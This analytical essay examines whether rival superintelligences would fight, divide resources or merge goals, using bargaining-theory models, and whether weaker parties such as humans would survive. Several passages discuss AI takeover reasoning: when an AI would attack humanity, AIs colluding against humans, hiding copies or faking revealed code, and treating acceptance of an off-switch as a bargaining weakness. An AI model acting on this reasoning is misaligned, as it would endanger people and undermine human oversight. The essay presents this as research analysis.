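These checks on the leader were not designed to protect newcomers. Two equally strong superintelligences might each worry that a third would side with the other, and agree to stop any third from emerging. Several powers could then shut out the laboratory's AI as completely as a single one could.

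### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

If no agent wins the contest on Earth, one could still shut out the rest by gaining control of the solar system. If none does, the competition could spread through the galaxy, where an agent would have another chance to shut out the others.

The second stage matters because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. An agent could capture much more of it with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could seize more than 60 per cent of this energy. But even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. Followers would normally catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology, but they couldn't if the leader already owned most of the sunlight.

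A swarm would grow slowly at first and then faster, because the first collectors would power the mining that supplies material for more collectors. In Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's 2013 plan for building a swarm out of Mercury, the mining takes 31 years and 99 per cent of the material comes out in the last four. A builder with a small head start might look unimportant for decades and then, after about 36 years, have about five times as much energy as its rival. By the formula above, that ratio corresponds to a lead of about 2.3 doublings.

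Catching up would soon become expensive. Suppose the first mover's collectors cover 80 times their original area after four years of this growth, and 150 times after five. A rival trying to catch up after four years would have to launch 80 times as much as the first mover did. If the first mover spent $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion. A large country could raise that much money, but it would have more difficulty building and launching the collectors before the first mover's array had grown several times larger again.

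Several owners might also struggle to share the Sun. A collector closer to the Sun can shade the ones behind it, so competitors could keep moving their collectors inward until the heat became too great. Whoever had the best design might then capture most of the energy without fighting.

The calculation assumes that the second mover waits, which is doubtful. Machines that can build copies of themselves in space could probably do so on Earth too. Every group that had them would start expanding at once, because with such fast growth a year's delay would be like a present-day country choosing not to grow for a century. Long gaps would then exist only between groups that had the technology and groups that did not. Growth on Earth might also determine whether the first superintelligence could shut out later ones before anyone had built much in space.

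The decades could also shrink to a few years. Mercury has a mass of roughly 10^23 kilograms, so a colony of a billion kilograms would have to grow by a factor of 10^14 to use all of it. That takes about 46.5 doublings, or about four years at one doubling a month. Waste heat or a shortage of some rare material could slow the work a great deal, but if doubling took only a month, a race to the Sun could follow the race on Earth almost immediately.

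A weaker power might still overtake a stronger one by investing heavily in space while its rivals concentrated on Earth. It might even disguise the work as ordinary asteroid mining for a few years, since thin collectors turned edge-on would be very hard to see from Earth. This seems unlikely to begin from today's technology, because nobody has a self-sufficient factory in space. Developing one would probably take a larger effort than the Apollo programme, and an effort that large would be hard to conceal. A rival on Earth with much better AI might also defeat the owner of a swarm, despite having far less energy.

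The galaxy would probably be the last place where a single agent could take control. Whoever dominated the Sun's energy could interfere with other agents' launches, so a clear winner in the second stage would have a large advantage in the third. If nobody had won by then, several agents could send out probes, and none could easily reach most of the stars first.

### What do today's gaps between developers show?

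Several companies now build AI models of similar ability, and ideas spread quickly between them. Davidson mentions that OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, was enough to make such systems much easier for others to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. If this continues, several projects could reach superintelligence within months of each other. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, such a short delay improves the chance that more than one survives.

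But we should also expect a close race if the winner will take everything, because developers who believed this would spend heavily to keep up. Today's close race is therefore weak evidence about whether the first superintelligence could pull far ahead.

A better test of whether the first superintelligence could shut out later ones is how many rounds of self-improvement it could complete during its lead. Training a new leading model commonly takes three to six months, so an AI that improved itself by training a successor would complete only one or two rounds in a six-month lead. New chips and power stations also take months or years to build. Each further gain in performance has so far required a much larger increase in computing power, which suggests that a leader would meet diminishing returns. On this evidence, a small lead would probably stay small.

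A superintelligence might not need to train successors, however. It could learn new skills while it worked, as people do, or rewrite the ordinary software around its central model, which takes hours rather than months. If the leader's power doubles every year, a three-month gap gives a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1. If it doubles every week, the same gap gives about 8,000 to 1. We can learn about *L* by measuring present gaps, but the answer depends mostly on *T* after superintelligence arrives.

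Even *L* could change suddenly. Public comparisons can only include models that outsiders can test, and a company may keep a stronger one for its own research. Followers also learn from the leader's published results, and they can buy access to its model and train their own on its answers. The paperclip maker would need money only until it could take metal without paying. Once it stopped selling access, its rivals would lose one of their best ways of catching up.

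## Would rivals fight, divide the resources or merge their goals?

If no agent gets far enough ahead to shut out the rest, the paperclip maker and the pi calculator will have to deal with each other. Each would like all the metal. But a war would wreck factories and use up fuel that both want, so both could do better by agreeing beforehand on the division they expect the war to produce. Political scientists have long asked why states fight anyway, and much of their answer applies to any agents that weigh losses against gains.

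### The range of possible deals

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard model, in which two sides dispute a stake worth 1 and the winner of a war takes all of it. Suppose the paperclip maker would win with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the paperclip maker and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the pi calculator. Any division that gives the paperclip maker between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than war, and this set of divisions is called the bargaining range. In general, if one side wins with probability *p*, and the losses from fighting are *c*₁ for that side and *c*₂ for the other, the bargaining range for the first side's share runs from *p* − *c*₁ to *p* + *c*₂.

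The range of deals that both agents would prefer to war is as wide as their combined losses from fighting, so it exists whenever fighting causes any losses. Anyone who predicts a war therefore has to explain why the two would fail to reach or keep a deal, not just point out that they want the same metal and that no police force would stop them from fighting over it.

A deal can avoid a fight without preserving the weaker side's values. If the paperclip maker had a 0.95 chance of winning, fighting would be worth −0.05 to the pi calculator, so it would rather surrender everything than fight. The range of acceptable deals would then include one that gives the pi calculator nothing.

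Fearon's result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the stake is divisible. He finds three reasons rational sides could still go to war. They may have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the stake may be impossible to split. He considers the last reason by far the least convincing.

### What each side hides

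Suppose the paperclip maker thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and the pi calculator thinks it has a 60 per cent chance. If war would cost each of them 0.1 of the resources, the paperclip maker will not accept a share below 0.8 and the pi calculator will not accept one below 0.5, so no division satisfies both. In general, optimism rules out a deal when the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of war.

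Two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement of this kind means that at least one knows something the other doesn't. That agent could share what it knows, but it also has a reason to exaggerate its strength, since doing so might get it a better deal.

Uncertainty about costs can have the same effect. Suppose both sides agree that the paperclip maker would win with probability 0.7, but the paperclip maker does not know whether war would cost the pi calculator 0.05 or 0.25, and thinks these equally likely. If it demands 0.75 of the stake, the pi calculator will accept in either case. If it demands 0.95, the pi calculator will accept only if its costs are high, and otherwise there will be a war worth 0.6 to the paperclip maker. The larger demand is worth the average of 0.95 and 0.6, which is 0.775, while the smaller one guarantees only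 0.75. The paperclip maker therefore makes the larger demand and accepts an even chance of war, although a deal that both would prefer to war exists in every case.

Talking doesn't help, because a pi calculator that would lose a lot by fighting would claim that it would lose little, so the paperclip maker learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves for a model of this type that adding a round of announcements changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, provided the side making the demand does not choose at random.

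His main historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russia refused to compromise because its leaders thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its own strength, and revealing its plan would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI that had found a flaw in its rival's software would be in the same position, because the rival could fix the flaw as soon as it heard about it.

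Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He expects the two sides to disagree more than human enemies do about who would win. An AI's test scores are weak evidence of how well it would fight, nobody has ever fought such a war, and people may refuse to believe that an AI is a serious opponent. He excludes AIs far stronger than humanity because the stronger side's losses from war approach zero as the gap in power grows.

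Some of these difficulties would be smaller between two superintelligences, which would take each other seriously. They might also agree on a procedure for inspecting secrets. The pi calculator could commit itself to accepting a smaller share if the inspection showed that the paperclip maker had a hidden weapon. They could also settle the dispute by simulating the war. But an accurate simulation needs both sides' secrets, and revealing even the existence of a hidden weapon would prompt the rival to look for it. In deciding whether to agree to inspection, each agent would therefore have to weigh the value of keeping its secrets, just as it did when it chose to hide them.

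Secrets also don't always lead to war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that once they hold, explaining why a particular dispute became a war is much like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Promises that a stronger agent would break

Perfect information would not prevent every war. Suppose two rivals want a supply of metal that is worth 1 in each period, such as a year, and there are *N* more periods after the present one. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 once, and the winner gets the metal in every period. The paperclip maker's chance of winning is 0.7 now, but it is building better weapons, so its chance will be 0.95 from the next period onwards.

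If the pi calculator fights now, it has a 0.3 chance of winning *N* + 1 periods' worth of metal, less the cost of the war:

0.3(*N* + 1) − 0.1 = 0.3*N* + 0.2.

If the pi calculator waits, the paperclip maker can give it at most the whole stake, worth 1, in the present period. In the next period, the paperclip maker could get 0.95*N* − 0.1 by fighting, so it will not settle for less. The pi calculator can therefore get at most 0.05*N* + 0.1 from the later periods and 0.05*N* + 1.1 in total.

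| Later periods (*N*) | Fight now | Wait, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 30.2 | 6.1 |

The pi calculator attacks once *N* reaches 4. To avoid this, the paperclip maker would promise the pi calculator a larger share for ever, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once its weapons were ready, and both agents know this. Fearon makes the general point that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect anyone to attack it.

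These figures are biased toward peace because they assume that the pi calculator later gets the best terms the paperclip maker would accept rather than fight. In Fearon's own version, the rising side makes the demands, so the pi calculator gets only 0.05*N* + 0.9 by waiting, and fights once *N* reaches 3.

Every additional period adds 0.25 to the case for fighting, while the most that the paperclip maker can offer before it grows stronger stays at 1. Long horizons therefore make this kind of war more likely. Fearon's version with an endless future shows the same thing. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next period compared with this one, and let the rising side's chance of winning go from *p*₁ to *p*₂. The declining side attacks if

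δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²,

where *c* is its cost of war. With the numbers above and δ = 0.7, the left side is negative and there is peace. With δ = 0.99, the left side is about 0.24 and the right side is 0.00001. An agent that patient would attack even if its rival's chance were going to rise only from 0.70 to 0.72.

In this model, patience makes agents more willing to fight. People often hope for the opposite, because patient agents have more to gain from lasting cooperation. But the war causes only a one-time loss, which matters little to an agent that plans to use the metal for a million years. If the war permanently ruined part of the resources, the loss would recur in every period. In the example, over a very long future, the war would have to ruin more than a fifth of the resources to deter the pi calculator, and even that would deter it only if it could count on the best terms later.

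### Sudden growth, first strikes and dangerous concessions

Slow growth is much less dangerous than sudden growth. Suppose there are 1,000 later periods. If the paperclip maker's chance of winning jumps from 0.7 to 0.95 in one period, the pi calculator loses about 249 periods' worth of metal by waiting, and nobody could compensate it for that in advance. If the same increase takes 1,000 periods, the pi calculator loses only about 0.55 periods' worth by waiting for one period. The paperclip maker can give it that much from the current period's stake, and do the same in each later period. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that several kinds of war that Fearon had described separately all involve large, rapid shifts in power.

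The dispute over the speed of AI progress therefore also matters to whether rivals would fight. Rapid growth helps a leader to win, as the earlier comparison of lead times showed, but it also gives its rivals a reason to attack while they still can. Goldstein expects the shifts in power to be abrupt. More data and computing power have improved AI models fairly predictably, but particular abilities have sometimes appeared suddenly.

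A rising agent that foresees the attack has a reason to hold itself back. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make matching gains, which gave those rivals less reason to attack. The paperclip maker could hand over half of its new chip factories. But if its strength came mainly from software, it could give away a copy of its best program and still be unable to show that it hadn't kept a better one.

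Some concessions are dangerous because they shift power to the side that receives them. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because its leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Goldstein thinks self-improvement could play the same role between humans and AI, since any compromise that lets an AI improve itself a little also makes it a little stronger in the next negotiation. An AI would face the same problem if it agreed to an off-switch, because it would be weaker in every later dispute.

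An advantage to whoever attacks first can also make promises worthless. Suppose the paperclip maker would win with probability 0.85 if it struck first, but only 0.55 if the pi calculator did. The paperclip maker will attack unless it gets at least 0.75 of the resources, and the pi calculator will attack unless it gets at least 0.35. These shares add up to 1.1, which is more than there is to divide. Both agents would prefer a division of 0.7 to 0.3 over war, but neither could trust the other to respect it. Fearon compares rivals in this position to two gunslingers who would rather both live than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings cannot solve this, because the victim would have no later chance to retaliate.

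Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. The European powers of 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages mostly narrow the bargaining range, leaving less room for other mistakes. Attacks on software might narrow it more than railways and artillery did, since a successful first strike could leave the victim unable to respond within minutes of starting.

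The same reasoning applies to the governments that might own these systems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore any treaty it had signed, because nobody could punish it. Rivals might therefore attack it or sabotage its projects before it gained that advantage. The essay suggests building the AI to refuse to help its own country disempower others. That would work only if the other countries could verify that the AI would really refuse.

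### Stakes that nobody can split

The paperclip maker and the pi calculator can divide metal as finely as they like. They might have more trouble dividing control of a single network that watches the whole solar system, but they could take turns controlling it, trade control for something else, or draw lots. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to assign construction contracts.

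A lottery that gave the paperclip maker a 70 per cent chance of the network would be worth 0.7 to it and 0.3 to the pi calculator. Both would prefer this to war, which would be worth 0.6 and 0.2. But if the pi calculator lost the draw, it would have nothing, so it would have reason to fight for the 0.2 it could still expect from war. Powell concludes that indivisible stakes do not really remove the bargaining range, because there are still agreements that both sides prefer to war. The problem is whether both would keep them, which makes indivisibility another commitment problem.

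Lotteries could also help agents that like to gamble. An AI that wants every star in the galaxy to follow one design, and regards half a galaxy as worthless, would not be satisfied with a guaranteed share. A fair draw for the whole galaxy would give it the same chance of winning as a war, without the losses from fighting.

### How confident would an attacker have to be?

The leader that needed a 60 per cent chance of success before attacking was one case of a general rule. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes the same comparison of cooperation, victory and defeat central to whether an AI would turn on humanity. If *O* is the utility of the offer, *V* of victory and *D* of defeat, it attacks only if its chance of success is greater than

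(*O* − *D*) / (*V* − *D*).

Suppose an AI can either accept 25 of the 100 units of a resource or fight for all of them, and will get nothing if it loses. If its utility is proportional to its holdings, it fights when its chance of winning is above 25 per cent. If its utility grows with the square root of its holdings, 25 units are worth half as much to it as 100, so it fights only when its chance of winning is above 50 per cent.

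Shulman argues that an AI that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of it, has less reason to try than Omohundro's account of its drives suggests. He proposes building systems whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, and making credible promises that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

In a conference abstract the following year, Shulman argued that, apart from a narrow class of exceptions, agents with very different utility functions would be averse to risking their resources and would accept credible offers unless they were very likely to win. The paperclip maker looks like one of the exceptions, since its thousandth ton of metal makes as many paperclips as its first. Even agents that aren't drawn to risk may fight if the offers aren't credible. The pi calculator in the example of preventive war had no taste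 for risk, but it attacked because its rival would later have withdrawn any offer good enough to satisfy it.

### The price of an armed peace

The discussion so far has ignored the resources that rivals must keep spending on defences when they don't trust each other. Powell adds this spending to the usual model and finds that it can cause war by itself. Suppose each agent must spend 0.05 of the stake in every period to deter the other, while a war would use up resources equal to the whole stake for each agent and leave the winner with no need for defences. After 20 periods, each agent would have spent as much on defences as it would have on a war. If they expect the rivalry to last longer than that, both would rather fight than keep up their defences, although both would prefer to disarm if each could verify that the other had done so.

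*Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009) describes an unusual form this spending might take. An intelligent machine left alone would tend to arrange itself compactly to save energy. If it had a rival, it would have a reason to become as complicated as possible, so that the rival would waste resources trying to observe, model and fight it. The rival would do the same. Omohundro calls the result "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thinks this waste would give both sides a motive to find a peaceful alternative, in which some weaker parties might also survive.

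Agents have a real reason to defend themselves this way, but the defence hinders the peace it is meant to encourage. When each agent makes itself hard to understand, its rival is less able to judge its strength or check its promises. They would probably need some way to enforce an agreement before they could safely become simpler. The slides of *Creating a Cooperative Future* compare this to earlier steps in the history of life. Cells could form large bodies only with an immune system to deal with cancer, and human societies rely on police and courts. Two superintelligences would have to build their own means of enforcement, and each would worry about who controlled it.

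### Could rivals keep a war limited?

Both sides could survive a war. For example, two agents might fight over Mercury but leave each other's factories on Earth alone. The loser would then keep some influence, so the survival of its values depends a good deal on whether fighting can stop short of total war.

Goldstein models the choice between limited and unlimited war as a game. If both sides limit their fighting, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If neither does, each gets 0.1. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching the other, so it should limit its fighting only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

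Human enemies have often limited their fighting without a formal agreement by recognising the same obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. Goldstein worries that many of them would be missing between humans and AI. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, so it could not promise to spare human cities in return for humans sparing its own. One of his suggestions is to give AI systems a territory, which would at least create a border.

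Two superintelligences might do better at limiting a war with each other, because they would resemble each other more than either resembled us. Both would have computers, power supplies and perhaps planets to lose. But human limits on war also rest on centuries of precedent, and two recently built machines would have none of their own. Goldstein fears that a culture of restraint that took so long to develop may not carry over to new kinds of minds. The two machines could still explicitly agree on limits before a war, but it is unclear what would make either of them keep the agreement.

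### Merging goals

A machine might be able to change what it wants in order to become trustworthy, which a human government cannot easily do. Forum writers use the term "values handshake" for a deal in which two agents replace their separate goals with one compromise goal, usually by building or becoming a single agent that pursues it. Once they have merged, neither has a rival to deter, and growth in power no longer matters because all the power belongs to an agent that serves both goals.

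The usual example has one AI that wants red paperclips and another that wants blue ones. If the red AI is stronger, they might agree to turn 70 per cent of the metal into red paperclips and 30 per cent into blue. They might instead make only purple paperclips, if both value purple enough. Suppose each values a purple clip at 0.8 of one in its own colour. Turning 100 units of metal into 100 purple clips is then worth 80 to each AI, compared with 70 and 30 if they divide the metal. If purple were worth half as much as their own colour, the red AI would prefer to divide the metal.

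The simplest way to write down a combined goal is a weighted sum of the two utility functions:

*U* = *w* × *U*(red) + (1 − *w*) × *U*(blue).

Setting *w* to 0.7 usually does not divide the resources 70 to 30. If each AI's utility is just the number of paperclips in its colour, 70 red clips and 30 blue ones score 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58, while 100 red clips score 70. The merged agent would therefore make only red paperclips, and the blue AI would get nothing it values from the merger.

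The split depends on how quickly each AI's utility levels off. If utility grows with the logarithm of the number of clips, a weight of 0.7 produces 70 red clips and 30 blue ones. If it grows with the square root, the same weight produces about 84 red clips and 16 blue ones, and the blue AI would have to negotiate a red weight of about 0.6 to get 30 clips. When utilities are proportional to the number of clips, the agents can write the proportion into the new goal, for example by counting only complete sets of seven red clips and three blue ones. They could also draw lots, with a 70 per cent chance that all the clips are red.

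Disagreement about facts need not prevent a merger, and can even help. Suppose the red AI thinks a new reactor has a 90 per cent chance of working, and the blue AI thinks it has a 50 per cent chance. They could agree that red gets 80 per cent of the metal if the reactor works and 40 per cent if it fails, with blue getting the rest. Going by their own estimates, red would expect 76 per cent of the metal on average and blue would expect 40 per cent, so both would prefer this deal to a fixed split of 70 per cent for red and 30 per cent for blue.

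Relative power determines the terms, because neither AI will accept less than it could get by fighting. If the red AI's chance of winning is 0.7 and war would cost each side 0.1, a 70 per cent share for red is in the middle of the bargaining range. If the blue AI then builds a weapon that raises red's cost of war to 0.3 without improving blue's own chance of winning, red would accept as little as 0.4, and the middle of the range falls to 0.6. If they settle at the middle, blue gains a tenth of the metal without using the weapon. AIs that expect to merge next year may therefore spend this year building weapons. They could avoid that waste by basing the terms on the weapons each could have built, but they would then have to agree on how a war with those weapons would have gone.

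A merger would preserve both parties' values, even though neither original agent would survive. This possibility is a serious objection to the claim that competition must eliminate someone's values, but a merger would protect only the values of agents powerful enough to be worth including.

### Could an agent prove what it wants?

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI on LessWrong, expects AIs to coordinate much more easily than humans do, for example by merging their utility functions. One argument for this view is that a program could reveal its own code, whereas people cannot show each other their intentions.

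Sceptics reply that the program an agent reveals may not be the one it is running. A superintelligence would be good at writing a convincing fake, and forgers would become more capable along with inspectors. If a cooperative agent can pass some test of honesty, a deceptive one has a strong incentive to learn to pass it too. Even an honest agent might be unable to show what its goals are. Today's AI systems consist of billions of numbers set by training, and Goldstein points out that even their makers can explain little of how they will pursue a goal. Such a system could share all of its numbers without its rival learning its goals, and it might not know them in any detail itself.

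Supporters of mergers answer that the red and blue AIs could design a new AI together and build it in a place they both watch, with each checking every part. They would then transfer their resources to it gradually and finally shut themselves down. Neither would need to verify what the other really wants, because only the new AI's goals would matter, and both would have seen where those came from. This makes the problem much easier, since it is easier to check an AI while it is being built than to inspect a finished one from the outside.

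Each agent must still show that it has handed over everything. The red AI could keep a hidden copy of itself, or send a probe out of the solar system before the talks began. It could also delay the last step and hope that the blue AI shuts down first. Handing over resources in small steps limits what either can gain by stopping halfway. How much a hidden reserve matters depends on what it can do against the new agent. A copy with 1 per cent of the resources would stay at about 1 per cent if it and the new agent grew exponentially at the same rate, and the new agent could keep looking for it. A single hidden weapon that could destroy the new agent would matter far more.

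The agents also need time and some protection while they build. A growing agent might prolong the talks until it was strong enough to do without them, and that risk makes the preventive war in the earlier example attractive to the other side. Joint construction therefore seems most promising between agents that have similar strength, similar growth rates and few secret weapons. A weak agent that arrived late would need joint construction most but would also find it hardest to obtain.

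Proof of a rival's goals could also make some conflicts worse. Wars between states have sometimes begun because one side came to understand what the other wanted. Powell points to Britain in the 1930s, which became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. If two AIs could read each other perfectly, each might find that the other's goal ruled out any deal it could trust.

### Commitment races and threats

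The ability to make binding promises would solve many of these problems, but it also lets an agent commit to an unreasonable demand. In the original example, the paperclip maker's share could be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. If it rewrites itself so that it cannot accept less than 0.79, the pi calculator must choose between 0.21 and a war worth 0.2, so it accepts 0.21. The pi calculator would have preferred to commit first, by making itself unable to accept less than 0.39.

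| | Pi calculator stays flexible | Pi calculator commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip maker stays flexible** | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.61 and 0.39 |
| **Paperclip maker commits** | 0.79 and 0.21 | War: 0.60 and 0.20 |

The first number in each cell is the paperclip maker's payoff. The agent that commits first, and makes sure the other knows it, gets nearly all the benefit of avoiding war. Writers on AI call the resulting contest a commitment race. An agent in a hurry may commit before it has thought carefully about its rival, or even before it has met one. It may also prefer not to learn what its rival has done, because knowing about the rival's commitment would give it a reason to yield.

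If neither agent can see the other's choice in time, both may commit and end up at war. With the numbers in the table, each does better by committing unless it thinks its rival is more than 90 per cent likely to have committed. In one equilibrium, each commits with 90 per cent probability, so war follows 81 per cent of the time. War is less likely if the agents demand less. If the paperclip maker would hold out only for 0.75 and the pi calculator only for 0.35, then in the equivalent equilibrium each commits with 50 per cent probability and war follows 25 per cent of the time.

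One possible defence is a policy under which an unfair demand gets the other agent less than a fair one would. Suppose the pi calculator thinks a fair division gives the paperclip maker 0.7 and itself 0.3. If the paperclip maker demands 0.79, the pi calculator could accept only 52 per cent of the time and otherwise fight. The paperclip maker would then average slightly less than 0.7, so it would do better to ask for the fair share. This works if both agents know the policy and have the same idea of fairness. If the paperclip maker sincerely thinks 0.75 is fair and will not ask for less, the same policy leads to war about a third of the time. Greater intelligence would help the agents work out the consequences of each other's policies, but there may be no fact about which division is fair.

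The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI, traces destructive conflict to uncertainty about the other side's bargaining policy. In its *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, agents choose how hard to bargain under this uncertainty, and tougher policies bring larger rewards but a greater risk of fighting. Spite, which means wanting the other side to do badly as an end in itself, increases that risk because a spiteful agent minds the destruction of war less when its rival suffers too.

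If each agent counts every unit its rival receives as a loss of half a unit to itself, the range of shares for the paperclip maker that both agents would accept shrinks from between 0.6 and 0.8 to between about 0.67 and 0.73. If each counts its rival's gains as equal losses to itself, the only acceptable share is 0.7, and neither agent gains anything by choosing that division over war. A taste for costly revenge, which an agent might adopt as a deterrent, is similar to counting a rival's gains as losses. It could prevent attacks for as long as everyone believed in it, but it could also make any war that did break out harder to stop.

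Threats exploit what the victim values. A rival could try to extort the paperclip maker by threatening to destroy paperclips, and the paperclip maker could refuse on principle to give in. If rivals believe it will refuse, they gain nothing by making the threat or carrying it out. But they may not believe it, or may have already committed to carrying out the threat regardless. An AI that cared about people would have the most to fear from a threat being carried out, because its rivals could threaten people to influence it. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that conflict between AIs can greatly reduce the value of the future when at least one of them is trying to do what humans want.

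## Would several rivals leave room for weaker agents' values?

The paperclip maker and the pi calculator have a reason to bargain because each could inflict heavy losses on the other in a war. Humans, less capable AIs, and agents that arrive after stronger agents have divided everything might be unable to do that. These weaker parties would have to hope that the rivalry protects them, or that the rules the rivals make for each other also cover them.

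### Safety in numbers

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several superintelligences would probably be safer for humanity than one. They imagine each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning it shares humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AGIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can defend human interests.

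On average, humanity's values get a tenth of the resources in both cases. The argument therefore depends on a guaranteed tenth being worth more than a one-in-ten chance of everything, which is plausible. If value grows with the square root of resources, the guaranteed tenth is worth 32 per cent of the maximum and the gamble 10 per cent. People who mainly want humanity to survive would need far less than a tenth.

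The example also assumes that the AGIs' values vary independently. With twenty independent AGIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is 88 per cent. But if every developer uses the same training method, and any failure in it affects all twenty AGIs, the chance falls back to 10 per cent. Any aligned AGIs would also have to avoid defeat by a much larger number of misaligned ones.

Even without an aligned AGI, humans might gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. Suppose two AIs each have 45 per cent of all military power and humans have 10 per cent. Either AI could get a majority by allying with the humans, who could ask for a lot in return. But the two AIs could also join forces against the humans, and if humans had only a millionth of the power, hardly any contest would be close enough for their help to matter. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humans could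 also die as bystanders in a war between AIs. If such wars were likely to drag on, a single gamble on one AGI might be safer.

In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that rival AIs would obstruct each other's attempts to exterminate humanity. An AI would have a reason to prevent human extinction if it expected extinction to help its rivals more than itself. AIs might also be too busy with each other to attack humans, who could quietly rebuild their strength. In Wu's worst case, AIs enslave humans while humans are useful and later stop caring whether they live.

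The argument about obstruction works only if the rivals can't share the gains. Suppose humans hold 10 units of metal, and seizing it would use up 1 unit. The pi calculator would not want the paperclip maker to take it all. But if they seized it together and split the remaining 9, each would gain 4.5. Anything that helps the two rivals trust each other, such as inspection or a merger of goals, makes them less likely to fight but also makes it easier for them to rob a third party.

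### Would AIs keep property law?

In his blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on what they own if robots use the same law to keep the peace with us as they use among themselves. He compares life among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly care whether the locals will respect their property. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* adds that if robots gained power gradually and lawfully, they would have no more reason to exterminate us than we have to exterminate retirees.

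A small share of a much larger economy could still be a lot. If humans owned 1 per cent of an economy a thousand times the size of today's, they would have ten times as much as the whole world has now.

A much stronger agent could just take that 1 per cent. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the thought that, at first glance, a powerful agent gains by taking a human's property if the property's value, less the cost of stealing it, is greater than the value of anything the human might produce with it. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to an AI, stealing it would cost 5, and trading with its owner would bring in 20. Stealing is worth 95, so the AI steals. But if other AIs would then refuse to deal with the thief, and it would lose 80 in future business, stealing is worth only 15 and the AI does better to trade. The post describes a change of view, from thinking that law would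 protect humans only while AI was about as weak intellectually as they were, to a position somewhat closer to Hanson's.

Yudkowsky and Soares think other AIs would not punish an AI that stole from humans. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they point out that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his own hens. They argue that two AIs could respect each other's property without pretending that much slower and less intelligent creatures own most of the Earth. Humans never recognised the property of dodos, and our laws protecting animals reflect our own values and tastes. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They can't predict how the human residents would take over, but they are fairly sure that the mice would end up with little or no power.

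AIs may also have less use for law than people do. The abstract for *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, argues that law is valuable to humans partly because they can process only limited information, tend to be biased and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value it. If AIs could inspect each other's minds, they might trust one another without courts, and humans would then have no legal system shared with AIs to protect them.

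Hanson's argument is stronger if AIs would have trouble separating human property from their own. For example, if humans owned shares in the power stations that AIs use, and AIs had lent money to humans, cancelling every human claim would damage many AIs too. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson similarly recommends that humans and robots live intermingled under the same institutions, so that many natural alliances include both.

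AIs might also fear being the next to lose their property. This year's strongest AI could be obsolete in five years and would then benefit from a rule that protects the obsolete. Workers who expect to retire have a similar reason to respect pensions. The AIs' reason is weaker if old AIs can upgrade themselves, and it disappears if AIs can reliably enforce a rule that protects old machines but not people.

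*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs the rights to hold property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that humans and AIs both gain from many small trades and have a reason to keep the peace. One of its co-authors concedes in a forum discussion that conditions could change so that humans and AGIs no longer have any mutually beneficial trades to make.

Property law could work against latecomers. Humans own nearly everything today, so a law that respects existing ownership favours humans. The third AI would own nothing. If the paperclip maker and the pi calculator had legal title to the whole solar system, an honest court would reject any claim the third AI made to its resources.

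### Would capable AIs collude?

Point 34 of Yudkowsky's 2022 list *AGI Ruin* argues against relying on rivalry. In a world with humanity and twenty superintelligences that have different utility functions, Yudkowsky expects that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity", because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. Humans could watch two AIs design a joint successor, but probably couldn't tell a fair design from one that would cheat them.

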